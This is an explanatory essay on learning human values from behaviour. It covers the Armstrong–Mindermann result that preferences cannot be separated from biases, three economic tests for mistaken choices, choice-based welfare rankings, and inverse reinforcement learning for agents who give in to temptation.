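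These arguments are incomplete, because an object can contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program. The shortest program for printing a long table of square numbers contains the rule for squaring, so printing the rule as well adds almost nothing to its length. If people work by forming wants and then planning how to satisfy them, the shortest program for their behavior might already contain the sensible pair, in which case Occam's razor would select it. The submitted draft assumed that a person's biases remain complex even for someone who knows her policy. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but later found the explanation in the reply to the reviews convincing.

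Conjecture 9 still seems more likely true than false, because the brain probably doesn't separate wants from planning. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) points out that moral preferences about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. He suggests that preferences and biases may share many of the same mechanisms.

All five explanations of the woman at the drinks machines predict her behavior equally well. They differ only once an assistant uses the reward function to decide what to do for her. Physicists, by contrast, mainly want correct predictions. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where the razor works well even though one could write down a "law" that simply lists everything that ever happens.

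### Other measures of simplicity

Program length doesn't measure running time, and the greedy pair can take longer to run than the indifferent pair. To choose among 100 actions, the greedy planner looks up 100 rewards, and each lookup runs the policy again. The indifferent planner runs the policy once and never uses the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann outline a proof that the greedy planner can also run the policy just once if it can read the reward function's program, because it can then detect that the program is a disguised copy of the policy.

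Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude these two pairs, but a pair that behaves like the indifferent one in some situations and the greedy one in the others could still meet the requirement. At the drinks machines, for example, the woman might press left at machine 1 regardless of reward and press left at machine 2 because she wants to press left there.

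### The sign and scale of beta

In practice, modelers rarely consider all planners. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which fixes the planner except for the rationality parameter β. A small version of the same problem remains, because behavior depends only on the product of β and R.

The tea drinker's choices fix β times her utility gap at 0.85, and the earlier examples all used a positive β. She could also have a β of −1 and like coffee better by 0.85, in which case she usually picks the drink she likes less. Reversing both signs leaves every choice probability unchanged, as in Proposition 8. Assuming β is positive rules out the reversed reward, but no number of choices between tea and coffee can test this assumption.

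The assumption is easy to accept for the tea drinker. If β has the same sign everywhere, a single outside fact, such as which option she prefers in one case, would also settle that sign. But people can choose well in some situations and badly in others. If the woman at the drinks machines wants tea, her β is positive at machine 1 and negative at machine 2.

A modeler who assumes a positive β at both machines can let the reward depend on the button and the machine, or only on the drink. In the first case, the fitted reward makes pressing left better at both machines, much as in the greedy pair. In the second, the best fit is indifference between tea and coffee, which predicts that she presses each button half the time. Ten presses of the left button at each machine would be enough to refute this prediction, but not to determine whether to change the reward or let β be negative at one of the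 machines.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges the same problem for inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from observed actions) in general. A misspecified model still yields a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own.

Fixing β at a positive number also sets the scale of the reward. The reward function's limits of −1 and 1 only partly determine that scale. They make the largest possible gap 2, so the tea drinker's β must be at least 0.42, but it has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the scale as harmless because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. That is true when an assistant serves one person, but an assistant that adds up the rewards of several people would also need to know how their scales compare.

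### Watching people in more situations

When actions have later consequences, even a Boltzmann model with a known β leaves part of the reward open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behavior then determines the reward only up to a potential, a number Φ(s) attached to each situation s. The reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the average of Φ over the situations that a may lead to) − Φ(s)

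produces the same behavior as r, where γ is the weight that the person gives to the next moment compared with the present one. If γ is 1, the extra terms work like a deposit. Someone who gains five points whenever she enters the kitchen and loses them when she leaves has no additional reason to go there, so her behavior can't reveal whether the five points exist.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) mentions learning in different environments as a remedy for this kind of ambiguity. If actions lead to different places in a new environment, the deposits may no longer cancel out, and a reward that includes them may predict the wrong behavior.

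But the remedy assumes the planner is known. When it isn't, observations in more environments only produce a longer policy, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, which more data may not resolve.

This seems to conflict with common sense, because we could learn what Alice wants from how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does after glimpsing his cards. In a blog post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that this would normally work, but replies that it relies on assumptions about how people work. An Alice who wants Bob could in theory act exactly as a money-seeker would in every situation. She would take Bob's money after seeing his cards, turn down his advances, and tell her friends that she only cares about winning. We dismiss this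 possibility because no human we know of is like that. That is a good reason, but it depends on how we have interpreted everyone else's behavior.

When several rewards fit the data, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) suggest in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the system maximize performance under the worst of them. This can work well if the model has already excluded most rewards. It is of little use if every reward fits, as in Theorem 1, because an assistant at the drinks machines that considers only the worst case would do as well choosing at random.

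### Looking inside the agent

Theorem 1 concerns behavior, but we might learn more from how a person produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both call in the hand described above, but anyone who reads the code would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants to lose to Bob.

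The conclusion depends on what the variables mean. Both programs store their estimate as P_win, but if the number in the second program is really Bob's chance of winning, then Alice calls when Bob will probably lose, as a money-seeker would, and in this hand she has mistaken his confidence for a bluff. A brain has no variable names, but Armstrong suggests in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* that brain scans could help by showing how a brain handles particular concepts.

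A program can leave an agent's goal open even when none of its variable names are doubtful. Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose complete program is to keep pressing one button, starting with button 0, and to switch between buttons 0 and 1 each time an outsider presses a button X. The agent might want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, with X freeing it from annoying social obligations. Or X might change which button it enjoys.

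Examining an agent's internals is still worthwhile, because two agents with the same policy can work differently. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking for the mental models in which people label outcomes as better or worse, and treating these labels as the raw material of preferences. He calls this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about a person's values that her behavior can't establish. Another commenter found the approach promising but doubted that neuroscience could find these labels within ten years. The commenter also pointed out that a person who imagines someone else has a model of that person in her head, which includes labels that aren't her own.

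### Whether preferences are facts

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be never follow from claims about what is without extra assumptions. They treat behavior as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought." The comparison fits the question of what an assistant ought to do for a person better than the question of what she wants, since what she wants may be a fact about her. In that case, the theorem would show only that her behavior is insufficient evidence for that fact.

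In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that to say an agent has certain preferences is to interpret it in a certain way, not to state a fact about it. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how we predict the behavior of things by treating them as rational agents. He thinks people interpret each other easily because evolution has given them an ability to empathize. An AI system without this ability could predict human behavior perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and in his view it wouldn't be wrong.

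He was responding to a commenter called Veedrac, who objected that this confuses preferences with the numbers that represent them. A temperature scale can give higher numbers to hotter things or to colder things, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, one person may really like something that another dislikes, even if a modeler can reverse the numbers.

A comment on another Armstrong post, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, illustrates the point with two versions of a chess program. One searches for the move with the highest score, while the other flips the sign of every score and searches for the lowest. If the second version runs on a computer that also swaps its codes for positive and negative numbers, exactly the same wires light up in both machines. It is then hard to see how one machine could be trying to win and the other trying to lose.

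The temperature analogy is persuasive, and it suggests that a reward and its reversal may sometimes be two descriptions of the same person rather than two theories about her. But an AI system that maximizes the numbers still needs a scale on which higher means better. Veedrac would settle the direction by how experiences feel, since misery is bad whatever number a modeler gives it. This seems right for clear cases such as severe pain, but a value learner that observes only what people do and say still needs an assumption about how feelings relate to behavior.

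### Why people mostly agree

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls learning human values "impossible in theory, doable in practice". He is fairly optimistic because an AI system could adopt the assumptions people share.

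A commenter replied that these assumptions are as hard to identify as preferences, since an observer has to infer both from behavior. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he doesn't think it is impossible. He also sees an advantage in them, because an AI system that had learned how people interpret each other could apply this to anyone, whereas you can't learn much about one person's values from another's. However, agreement between people doesn't prove that their assumptions are accurate, because they can share a blind spot, and psychologists discovered many biases only recently.

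Programmers often supply such assumptions without noticing. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains a neural network to detect clickbait, which he defines roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers choose the first examples, label doubtful cases, correct errors and decide when the results are good enough. They would do similar work for a system that recognizes dogs, but they could check those labels against a fairly objective definition. Each clickbait label depends on the programmers' judgment about which clicks are mistakes. Their judgments will usually match the users' own because people are similar, but may be wrong for users who differ from the programmers.

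A commenter on the same post suggested assuming that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at satisfying them. The commenter conceded that the resulting values would be wrong, but thought they would be closer to the truth than arbitrary ones. Armstrong expected them to be meaningless, since the simplest values are no values at all. They didn't settle the disagreement, and who is right probably depends on what "fairly good" means. A precise account of where people do well and where they fail would already contain most of the normative assumptions.

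How many of these assumptions an AI system would need is an open question. In his 2020 post, Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few clear examples of preferences and biases, and these labels let an AI system use everything people have written about the subject. Without the labels, the system could treat a psychology paper as just another example of human behavior rather than as information about biases. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled that a few examples don't generalize. For instance, he considers anchoring formally very close to a taste preference and quite unlike hindsight bias.

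Language models trained on human writing now use words such as "preference" and "bias" much as people do, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario. The evidence is weaker for cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, such as the Allais paradox.

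## Three tests of which choices are mistakes

Behavior alone can't separate what people want from how they err, so anyone who wants to discount mistaken choices needs another way to recognize them. Economists face this problem whenever they recommend a tax or a default setting on the grounds that people would otherwise choose badly. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) applied three of the methods economists use to the same kinds of choices and got conflicting answers.

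Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the chooser's information, full knowledge of her objectives and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a mental shortcut can make sense for someone who wants to save effort and still lead to a worse choice than the planner's. The analyst sets aside the choices that a test flags and uses the rest to infer what the person wants. Passing a test doesn't show that a choice was good. Bernheim and colleagues worry more about flagging a good choice than about missing an improvable one, because other tests may catch what one test misses, while a false alarm may lead a government to overrule a good choice.

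A person can misunderstand her options, fail to find the best one, or pursue the wrong objective. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever establish that someone has the wrong objective. If someone drinks too much soda because she doesn't know it is bad for her health, an analyst can show that she lacks this fact. But the analyst has no missing fact to point to if she knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it.

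### The experiment

The main experiment had 999 participants in the United States, who each made 20 choices online. Some choices were between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $25 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $30. The sure amount was always one dollar more or one dollar less than the gamble paid on average, so someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time. In other tasks, the chances of winning each amount were a fifth as large, as in the common ratio experiments.

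The remaining choices looked similar but involved no risk. Both kinds of task showed two bags of colored tickets, but in the risk-free tasks every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to calculate. For example, a bag paid 0.8 × $30 for certain instead of offering an 80 percent chance of $30. These tasks had a right answer, the bag that paid more.

Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They also filled in a table for each option with the chance of drawing each color and what that color paid. A third of them filled in the tables after making all their choices, and the rest did so just before each choice.

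People who started with the tables chose the sure amount over the gamble 74 percent of the time, which is a lot of caution for such small stakes. They also showed the common ratio effect, choosing the safer option 15 percentage points less often when the chances were scaled down.

### Three conflicting verdicts

The first test flags a choice as a misunderstanding if the person filled in the table incorrectly, which happened in 11 percent of the gambling tasks. Participants took the sure amount 75 percent of the time when their tables were correct and 67 percent when they weren't. The common ratio effect was 15 points with correct tables and 8 with incorrect ones. Both results were closer to random choice when the tables were incorrect, so misunderstandings probably added noise. They don't seem to have caused the caution or the common ratio effect.

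The second test flags choices that people aren't confident about. With a cutoff of 50 on the confidence scale, it also flags 11 percent of choices. Participants chose the safer option in 43 percent of the flagged choices and 78 percent of the others. The common ratio effect was 19 points among the confident choices and reversed to −15 among the flagged ones. By this test, the people who take risks may be the ones choosing badly.

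The third test, pattern matching, checks whether the same pattern appears in choices where it is objectively wrong. Among participants who filled in the tables last, 24 percent of the risk-free choices were wrong, and the errors resembled the choices between gambles. Participants picked the option that corresponded to the sure amount 64 percent of the time, when 50 percent would have been correct. They also showed a 14-point "common ratio effect," although no chances were involved. By this test, both patterns are due to error.

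| Test | What it assumes | Verdict on caution and the common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The analyst has asked about the facts that matter to the chooser | No sign of error |
| Low confidence | People who report low confidence think they may have chosen badly | Their absence is a sign of error |
| Pattern matching | The same flaw in reasoning causes both patterns | Both are errors |

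An assistant that discarded the choices flagged by either of the first two tests would still choose sure things for most of these people. If it accepted the third test's result, it would presumably ignore their caution and choose whichever option pays the most on average.

### Checking the assumptions

The risk-free tasks have right answers, so they can be used to check the misunderstanding test. Participants chose correctly 97 percent of the time when they had filled in the tables correctly, and 65 percent when they hadn't. Still, a quarter of the wrong choices were made by participants who had filled in the tables correctly. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some of these participants didn't trust their own arithmetic and preferred the option that needed none.

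The test probably misses more mistakes with gambles because there is more to get wrong. Someone can correctly record that 80 tickets in 100 pay $30 and still give that chance too little weight, the error one of the advisers in the lottery section suspected. Asking more questions only partly fixes this. If the analyst also asks for a gamble's average payment, the test will flag people who can't calculate it, including those who don't care about it.

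To check the confidence test, Bernheim and colleagues had 600 new participants rate eight possible reasons for not being fully confident in their choices. Four of the reasons, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut, suggest that a better choice may have been available. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent or having picked something risky, don't suggest this. For choices between gambles, reasons in the first group got a top rating 22 percent of the time and reasons in the second group 87 percent of the time (the figures add up to more than 100 percent because of ties). The riskiness of the chosen option got a top rating half the time.

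Choosing a gamble lowers people's confidence because they might lose, so the test flags gambles whether or not they were good choices, which explains the odd result. Asking a more precise question helped only a little. When Bernheim and colleagues asked another 349 people how certain they were that an option was their best decision, given their preferences and the available information, the figures were 38 and 81 percent.

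Bernheim and colleagues argue that low confidence is poor evidence of error even if people are also wrong about why they lack confidence, because nobody can then rule out the harmless reasons for it.

Pattern matching has a different problem, because people can mistake a risk-free task for a gamble. When participants filled in the tables first, they described at least one option as risky in 12 percent of the risk-free tasks. In those tasks they picked the "safe" option 71 percent of the time and showed a 23-point common ratio effect. In the other risk-free tasks, they picked it 53 percent of the time and the effect was 4 points. The errors may therefore resemble the choices between gambles because some participants thought they were gambling and acted on their usual attitude to risk.

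The results of changing the presentation support this explanation. In the table, "safe" means the option that corresponds to the sure amount. The last two rows come from an experiment that used identical pictures for gambles and risk-free tasks.

| Presentation | Gambles: sure amount chosen | Gambles: common ratio effect | Risk-free: "safe" option chosen | Risk-free: "common ratio effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
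| Tables after all choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Identical pictures, no reminder | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Identical pictures, with reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea used pattern matching to argue that theories designed to explain such attitudes to risk probably reveal little about what is good for people. Banki and colleagues then found that the pattern in his risk-free tasks came disproportionately from people who had failed comprehension questions. Oprea answered that these people may be inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, they should also show stronger patterns when they choose between gambles. That was true in Oprea's data, but in Bernheim and colleagues'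 experiments the patterns were slightly stronger among people who had made no comprehension errors.

A defender of pattern matching could still argue that a clearer task also removes the flaw that distorts choices between gambles. The analyst can't settle this by checking whether the patterns match, because that would be circular. But people also seem to approach risk-free tasks and gambles differently. In the experiment with the reminder, 82 percent said they had made calculations in the risk-free tasks, compared with 48 percent for gambles. The case against pattern matching is therefore strong here. This doesn't show that the caution is sensible, only that this test gives no good reason to call it an error.

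### Regret and other things people say

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests using what people say about their own choices. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" gives some evidence of what she wanted, and if she adds that she knew at the time it was wrong, she also gives evidence that she was irrational. The best argument for this standard is that people already use it to understand themselves and each other. It also relies on the chooser's judgment of her mistakes rather than an outsider's.

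But people lie, leave things out and misjudge themselves. An AI system could learn from a database of labeled lies to discount unreliable statements, but the labels would also be human statements and could be unreliable too. Armstrong acknowledges this and proposes starting with emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. Programmers would first train the system to recognize the emotions and stories they care about, and only then let it interpret people's answers and ask its own questions.

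Armstrong uses anchoring to illustrate why emotions matter. Suppose people offer more for a product after hearing a high number, and also offer more if the seller compliments them than if he insults them. In a third version, the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. The change in behavior could be the same each time, but Armstrong calls the first a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. He explains that we think of pride and reputation as things people really care about, and of random numbers as irrelevant. A commenter adds that someone could in principle enjoy being influenced by numbers and would then be paying for a pleasure, which choices alone couldn't rule out, as with Alice and Bob.

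The confidence experiments suggest that stated regret would need to be interpreted carefully. A woman who turns down 3,000 for an 80 percent chance of 4,000 and wins nothing will probably regret it, even if she would make the same choice again. Armstrong distinguishes regret about a decision from regret about an outcome, but many of Bernheim and colleagues' participants seem to have mixed up the two when they rated their confidence, even after a comprehension check.

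A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences underlie both, any difference must come from bias. For example, people seem to be more patient in the choices they approve of than in the ones they make. The comparison may show that a bias exists, but not whether it is in the choice or the approval, since people can also approve of things because they sound respectable. It also misses any bias that affects both equally.

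Armstrong also argues that a standard can be short even if the values it identifies are complicated. Suppose an agent's program contains one part that scores every possible history and another that picks actions according to those scores. A short rule could search the program for two such parts and report the scores as the agent's reward, even if the scoring part ran to millions of lines. So the complexity of human values doesn't by itself mean that programmers would have to write them all down. But this rule would find nothing in a human brain, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have one that would.

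### Ranking options only when choices agree

Another approach doesn't judge which choices are errors. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. The following example has the same structure as one of theirs.

| Available drinks | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Tea |
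| Coffee, juice | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Juice |
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea |

Tea and coffee are both available in the first and last rows, and she never chooses coffee there, so tea is better than coffee. Coffee is better than juice for the same reason. But when tea and juice are both available, she chooses each once, so the rule doesn't rank them. An assistant that can offer all three drinks should offer tea, because it is the only one that isn't worse than another. If it has only tea and juice, either is acceptable.

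Her choices between pairs form a circle, but the rule never produces one. If it ranked each option in a circle above the next, she could never choose any of them from a menu that contained them all, yet she has to choose something. The rule therefore depends on what she picks from the full menu. Without the last row of the table, it would rank the drinks in a circle, and the ranking would not show which of the three to choose.

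Under this rule, the analyst never concludes that a person could improve on a choice the analyst accepts as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule ranks at least as many pairs as any other rule with this property. It doesn't count the common ratio effect as a mistake, because the two pairs of lotteries contain different options, so a person can choose the safer lottery in one pair and the riskier lottery in the other without contradicting herself.

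The main weakness of Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that it ranks few options when people are inconsistent. If we apply it to individual occasions, it leaves tea and coffee unranked for the tea drinker who picks coffee three times in ten, and also for someone who picks coffee once in a hundred. More data makes the rule less informative. If the chance of picking coffee is 1 percent each time, the rule has a 90 percent chance of ranking tea above coffee after ten choices, but only a 37 percent chance after a hundred. Under Boltzmann rationality every option has some chance of being chosen, so with enough data the rule would rank nothing. Bernheim and Rangel designed it for settled patterns, such as choosing differently when a menu lists the options in a different order. An analyst could remove random slips before applying it, but that requires a noise model.

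Bernheim and Rangel give two objections to assuming that a person prefers whichever option they choose in most situations. First, the count depends on which situations the analyst includes, and it is easy to invent more of them. Second, the person may choose best in the rare situation, for example if it is the only one in which someone has explained the options clearly.

The analyst also has to decide what the options are. The woman who always presses the left button gets tea from one machine and coffee from the other. If the options are drinks, her choices conflict and the rule doesn't rank tea against coffee. If the options are buttons, left is better than right. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still matter to her in the same way if someone else chose for her. She would still care about the taste of the drink, but probably not about which button the other person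 pressed, so the options should be drinks. They accept that analysts may disagree about which features define an option.

To rank more pairs, they let the analyst discard choices made by someone who misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car, though they don't want to be hit. Similarly, if the woman at the drinks machines believes that the left button always gives tea, the analyst can discard her choices at the machine where it gives coffee, and tea then ranks above coffee. But this brings back the problem of finding misunderstandings, and the 2026 experiment suggests that the best available test misses many of them.

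### Whether errors hide a rational chooser

The economists discussed so far mostly assume that removing errors leaves coherent preferences, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that many economists implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its preferences before they affect behaviour. These economists try to work out what the inner agent would choose, but they don't explain how it reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

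A 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler shows the difficulty. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had received the mug first and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Such a large difference seems irrational, but it doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. For a person with both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank $8 above the mug and $2 below it, but would not rank amounts between the two valuations against the mug.

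Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about cake, but knowledge and willpower may not settle how much he wants it today, so the cake's position could still affect his choice. If it does, no error in reasoning explains the effect, and correcting errors won't reveal a true preference about cake.

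They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone can agree that paying less is better. There is no such agreed ranking for mugs or cake. They are more critical of a proposal for doctors choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would fit prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers, replace the distorted weights with the true chances, and choose accordingly. The adviser who treated decision weights as misjudgments did the same with the lottery tickets. Both methods assume that the person has underlying preferences that obey expected utility theory.

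One reply to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden draws on the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their targets. He sees preferences as judgments based on reasons, so they can be mistaken like other judgments. On his view, satisfying preferences isn't what makes a life go well, but preferences are usually good evidence of what does. Their paper *'On the Econ within'* (2016) acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach it attacks.

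*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that the approach doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). An economist can then look for a coherent set of preferences without claiming that any part of the person reasons her way to them. This answers the psychological objection, though the paper also discusses two remaining challenges. But coherence alone can't show which valuation of the mug is a mistake, since always valuing it at $3.12 would be just as coherent as always valuing it at $7.12.

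A third reply is to do without hidden preferences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends Bernheim and Rangel's rule because it respects choices directly, without assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. This reply works for the basic rule, but Infante and colleagues find that rule unhelpful and regard discarding suspect choices as another way of purifying preferences. The 2026 definition of an improvable choice is more vulnerable to their objection, because it refers to a planner who knows the chooser's objectives. If the chooser has no settled objectives about mugs, the definition doesn't determine whether her choice is improvable.

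The objection seems right about cases like the mug, and Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, also calls the critique powerful. The objection has less force when a person has misunderstood a fact, as the visitors to Britain have. They want to avoid being hit, and we can know that without assuming that their preferences are complete and consistent.

### What could support a standard

Even if every standard for identifying mistakes rests on an assumption, some standards have more support than the analyst's opinion. This gives him a reason to choose one other than liking the answer it produces.

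One test is whether people agree that a choice is a mistake. Armstrong says he has never heard anyone argue that people really value products at prices close to random numbers they have just heard. An AI system that treats this anchoring effect as a bias would offend almost nobody. People agree much less about the Allais paradox, and Armstrong expects different cultures to resolve many conflicts between values differently. Where people disagree, a system that adopts one group's standard imposes it on the others.

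Another test is whether the chooser herself, after an explanation, agrees that she made a mistake. If the woman at the drinks machines learns that the buttons are reversed and starts pressing right at the second machine, we have good reason to call her earlier choices there mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice between one's earlier choices is just one more choice, and nothing in the choices themselves gives it special authority. They are right, but her later choice has authority because she now knows something she didn't know before. This argument is weaker when the explanation contains no new facts. An economist who tells someone that her lottery choices violate expected utility theory, and asks whether she wants to reconsider, may just be pressuring her.

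A standard is also more credible if its verdicts stay the same when the wording changes. Caution about gambles does well on this test, since people took the sure amount 74 to 78 percent of the time in every version of the 2026 experiments. The pattern-matching verdict does badly, because most of the match disappeared when people understood that there was no risk. The valuations of the mug also change with the wording, which is a reason not to treat either as the true one. However, people can make the same mistake under every wording, just as an optical illusion can persist however someone describes it.

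These considerations could help the adviser who had to choose between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. He could describe the tickets to the woman once as single draws and once as two-stage draws, and ask which ticket she wants each time. If she picks the 4,000 ticket both times, he has a reason to buy it that doesn't depend on his own view of expected utility theory. If her answer changes with the description, he could ask her which description she finds more helpful. If she has no answer, he would have no good grounds for calling either choice a mistake.

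## Inferring rewards from the actions of a person who gives in to temptation

The previous section tested choices one at a time. A value learner that observes people's daily lives instead gets long sequences of actions, most of which matter only because of where they lead. Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for such data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system finds the actions that earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and infers the reward function. The learner needs a description of the possible situations, the available actions and where each action may lead. It also needs a discount factor γ, which is the weight of the next moment relative to the present one, and an assumption about the person's planner. Most algorithms assume that the person acts optimally, is Boltzmann rational,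 or maximizes causal entropy (a relative of Boltzmann rationality described below), as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but none of these assumptions allows for temptation.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for temptation. In their main example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The same shop has another branch nearer to where she started. Her walk looks odd whatever she prefers, because she should have kept walking if she wanted the vegetarian meal and gone to the nearer branch if she wanted doughnuts.

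Hyperbolic discounting can explain the walk. It counts a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44, while $100 in 30 days counts for $3.23. Most algorithms assume exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. The ranking of two future rewards then never changes as they come closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that no other form of discounting has this property.

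A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the walk comes about. A doughnut is worth 6, the vegetarian meal is worth 14, and k is 1. The nearer branch is three steps from the start, the second branch four, and the cafe six. At the start, the meal counts for 14/7 = 2 and the nearest doughnut for 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut counts for its full 6, while the meal, still two steps away, counts for 14/3 ≈ 4.7, so she goes in.

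A learner that knows k can infer limits on the meal's value from the walk. The meal must be worth more than 10.5, because otherwise she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 18, because otherwise she would have resisted the doughnut. If k is 3, the limits are 11.4 and 42. A learner that doesn't know k can't use the walk alone to separate her impatience from her liking for the meal, much as it couldn't use the tea drinker's choices to separate β from the utility gap.

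Evans and colleagues call this woman naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A sophisticated discounter would foresee it and, if an eight-step detour avoided the second branch, would take it, because at the start the meal would still count for 14/9 = 1.56, slightly more than the nearest doughnut. Assuming hyperbolic discounting is therefore not enough to predict what a person will do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* makes the same point about someone who would like to buy a gym membership and exercise, but whose preferences change once she has bought it.

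The detour is also more informative than a direct walk. It shows that the meal is worth between 13.5 and 18, whereas a person without impatience who walked straight to the cafe would reveal only that it is worth more than 6. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites *Human irrationality* (2021) for the general point that a biased person can reveal more about her reward than an optimal one, if the learner knows the bias.

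### Why repeated lapses make a Boltzmann learner more confident

A Boltzmann learner that ignores discounting has to treat the walk as noise. Suppose β is 1, walking itself does not affect utility, and the learner compares two hypotheses, that doughnuts are better than the meal by 1 or that the meal is better by 1.

If she prefers doughnuts, both branches are equally good, so she heads toward the cafe half the time. She then goes into the second branch 73 percent of the time, so she ends up there this way on 37 percent of all trips. If she prefers the meal, she heads toward the cafe 73 percent of the time but then goes into the second branch 27 percent of the time, or on 20 percent of all trips. Each walk toward the cafe that ends in the second branch therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by 1.86. If the learner starts from even odds, the probability it assigns to her preferring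 doughnuts rises to 65 percent after one such walk, 96 percent after five and 99.8 percent after ten.

The learner takes her repeated trips toward the cafe as evidence that she values the meal, but it gives the lapses more weight. It also treats each lapse as an independent error, and ten independent errors of the same kind are very unlikely. Temptation produces the same lapse every time because the shop is always in the same place. Letting the learner estimate β wouldn't help, since such regular behavior looks like that of someone who rarely errs.

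A learner that allows for temptation can draw the opposite conclusion from the same ten walks. A naive discounter with little noise takes this walk nearly every time, while a doughnut lover takes it at most half the time because she has no reason to prefer the second branch. Each walk can double the odds in favor of temptation, to about 1,000 to 1 after ten. This holds only if the two branches are equally good. If the second one might have better doughnuts, a preference for that branch explains the walks just as well.

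An assistant ordering her lunch in advance would send doughnuts if it relied on the first learner and the vegetarian meal if it relied on the second. Evans and colleagues give the more serious example of someone who smokes every day and wants to quit. A model can predict this person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what she values.

### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions as their learner. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the lapse or the detour after two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

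In the second experiment, people saw one trip without any background and wrote their own explanations (31 people for the lapse and 40 for the detour). Temptation was among the top three explanations for both the people and the learner, but ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. One person suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, and another that he liked the second shop better.

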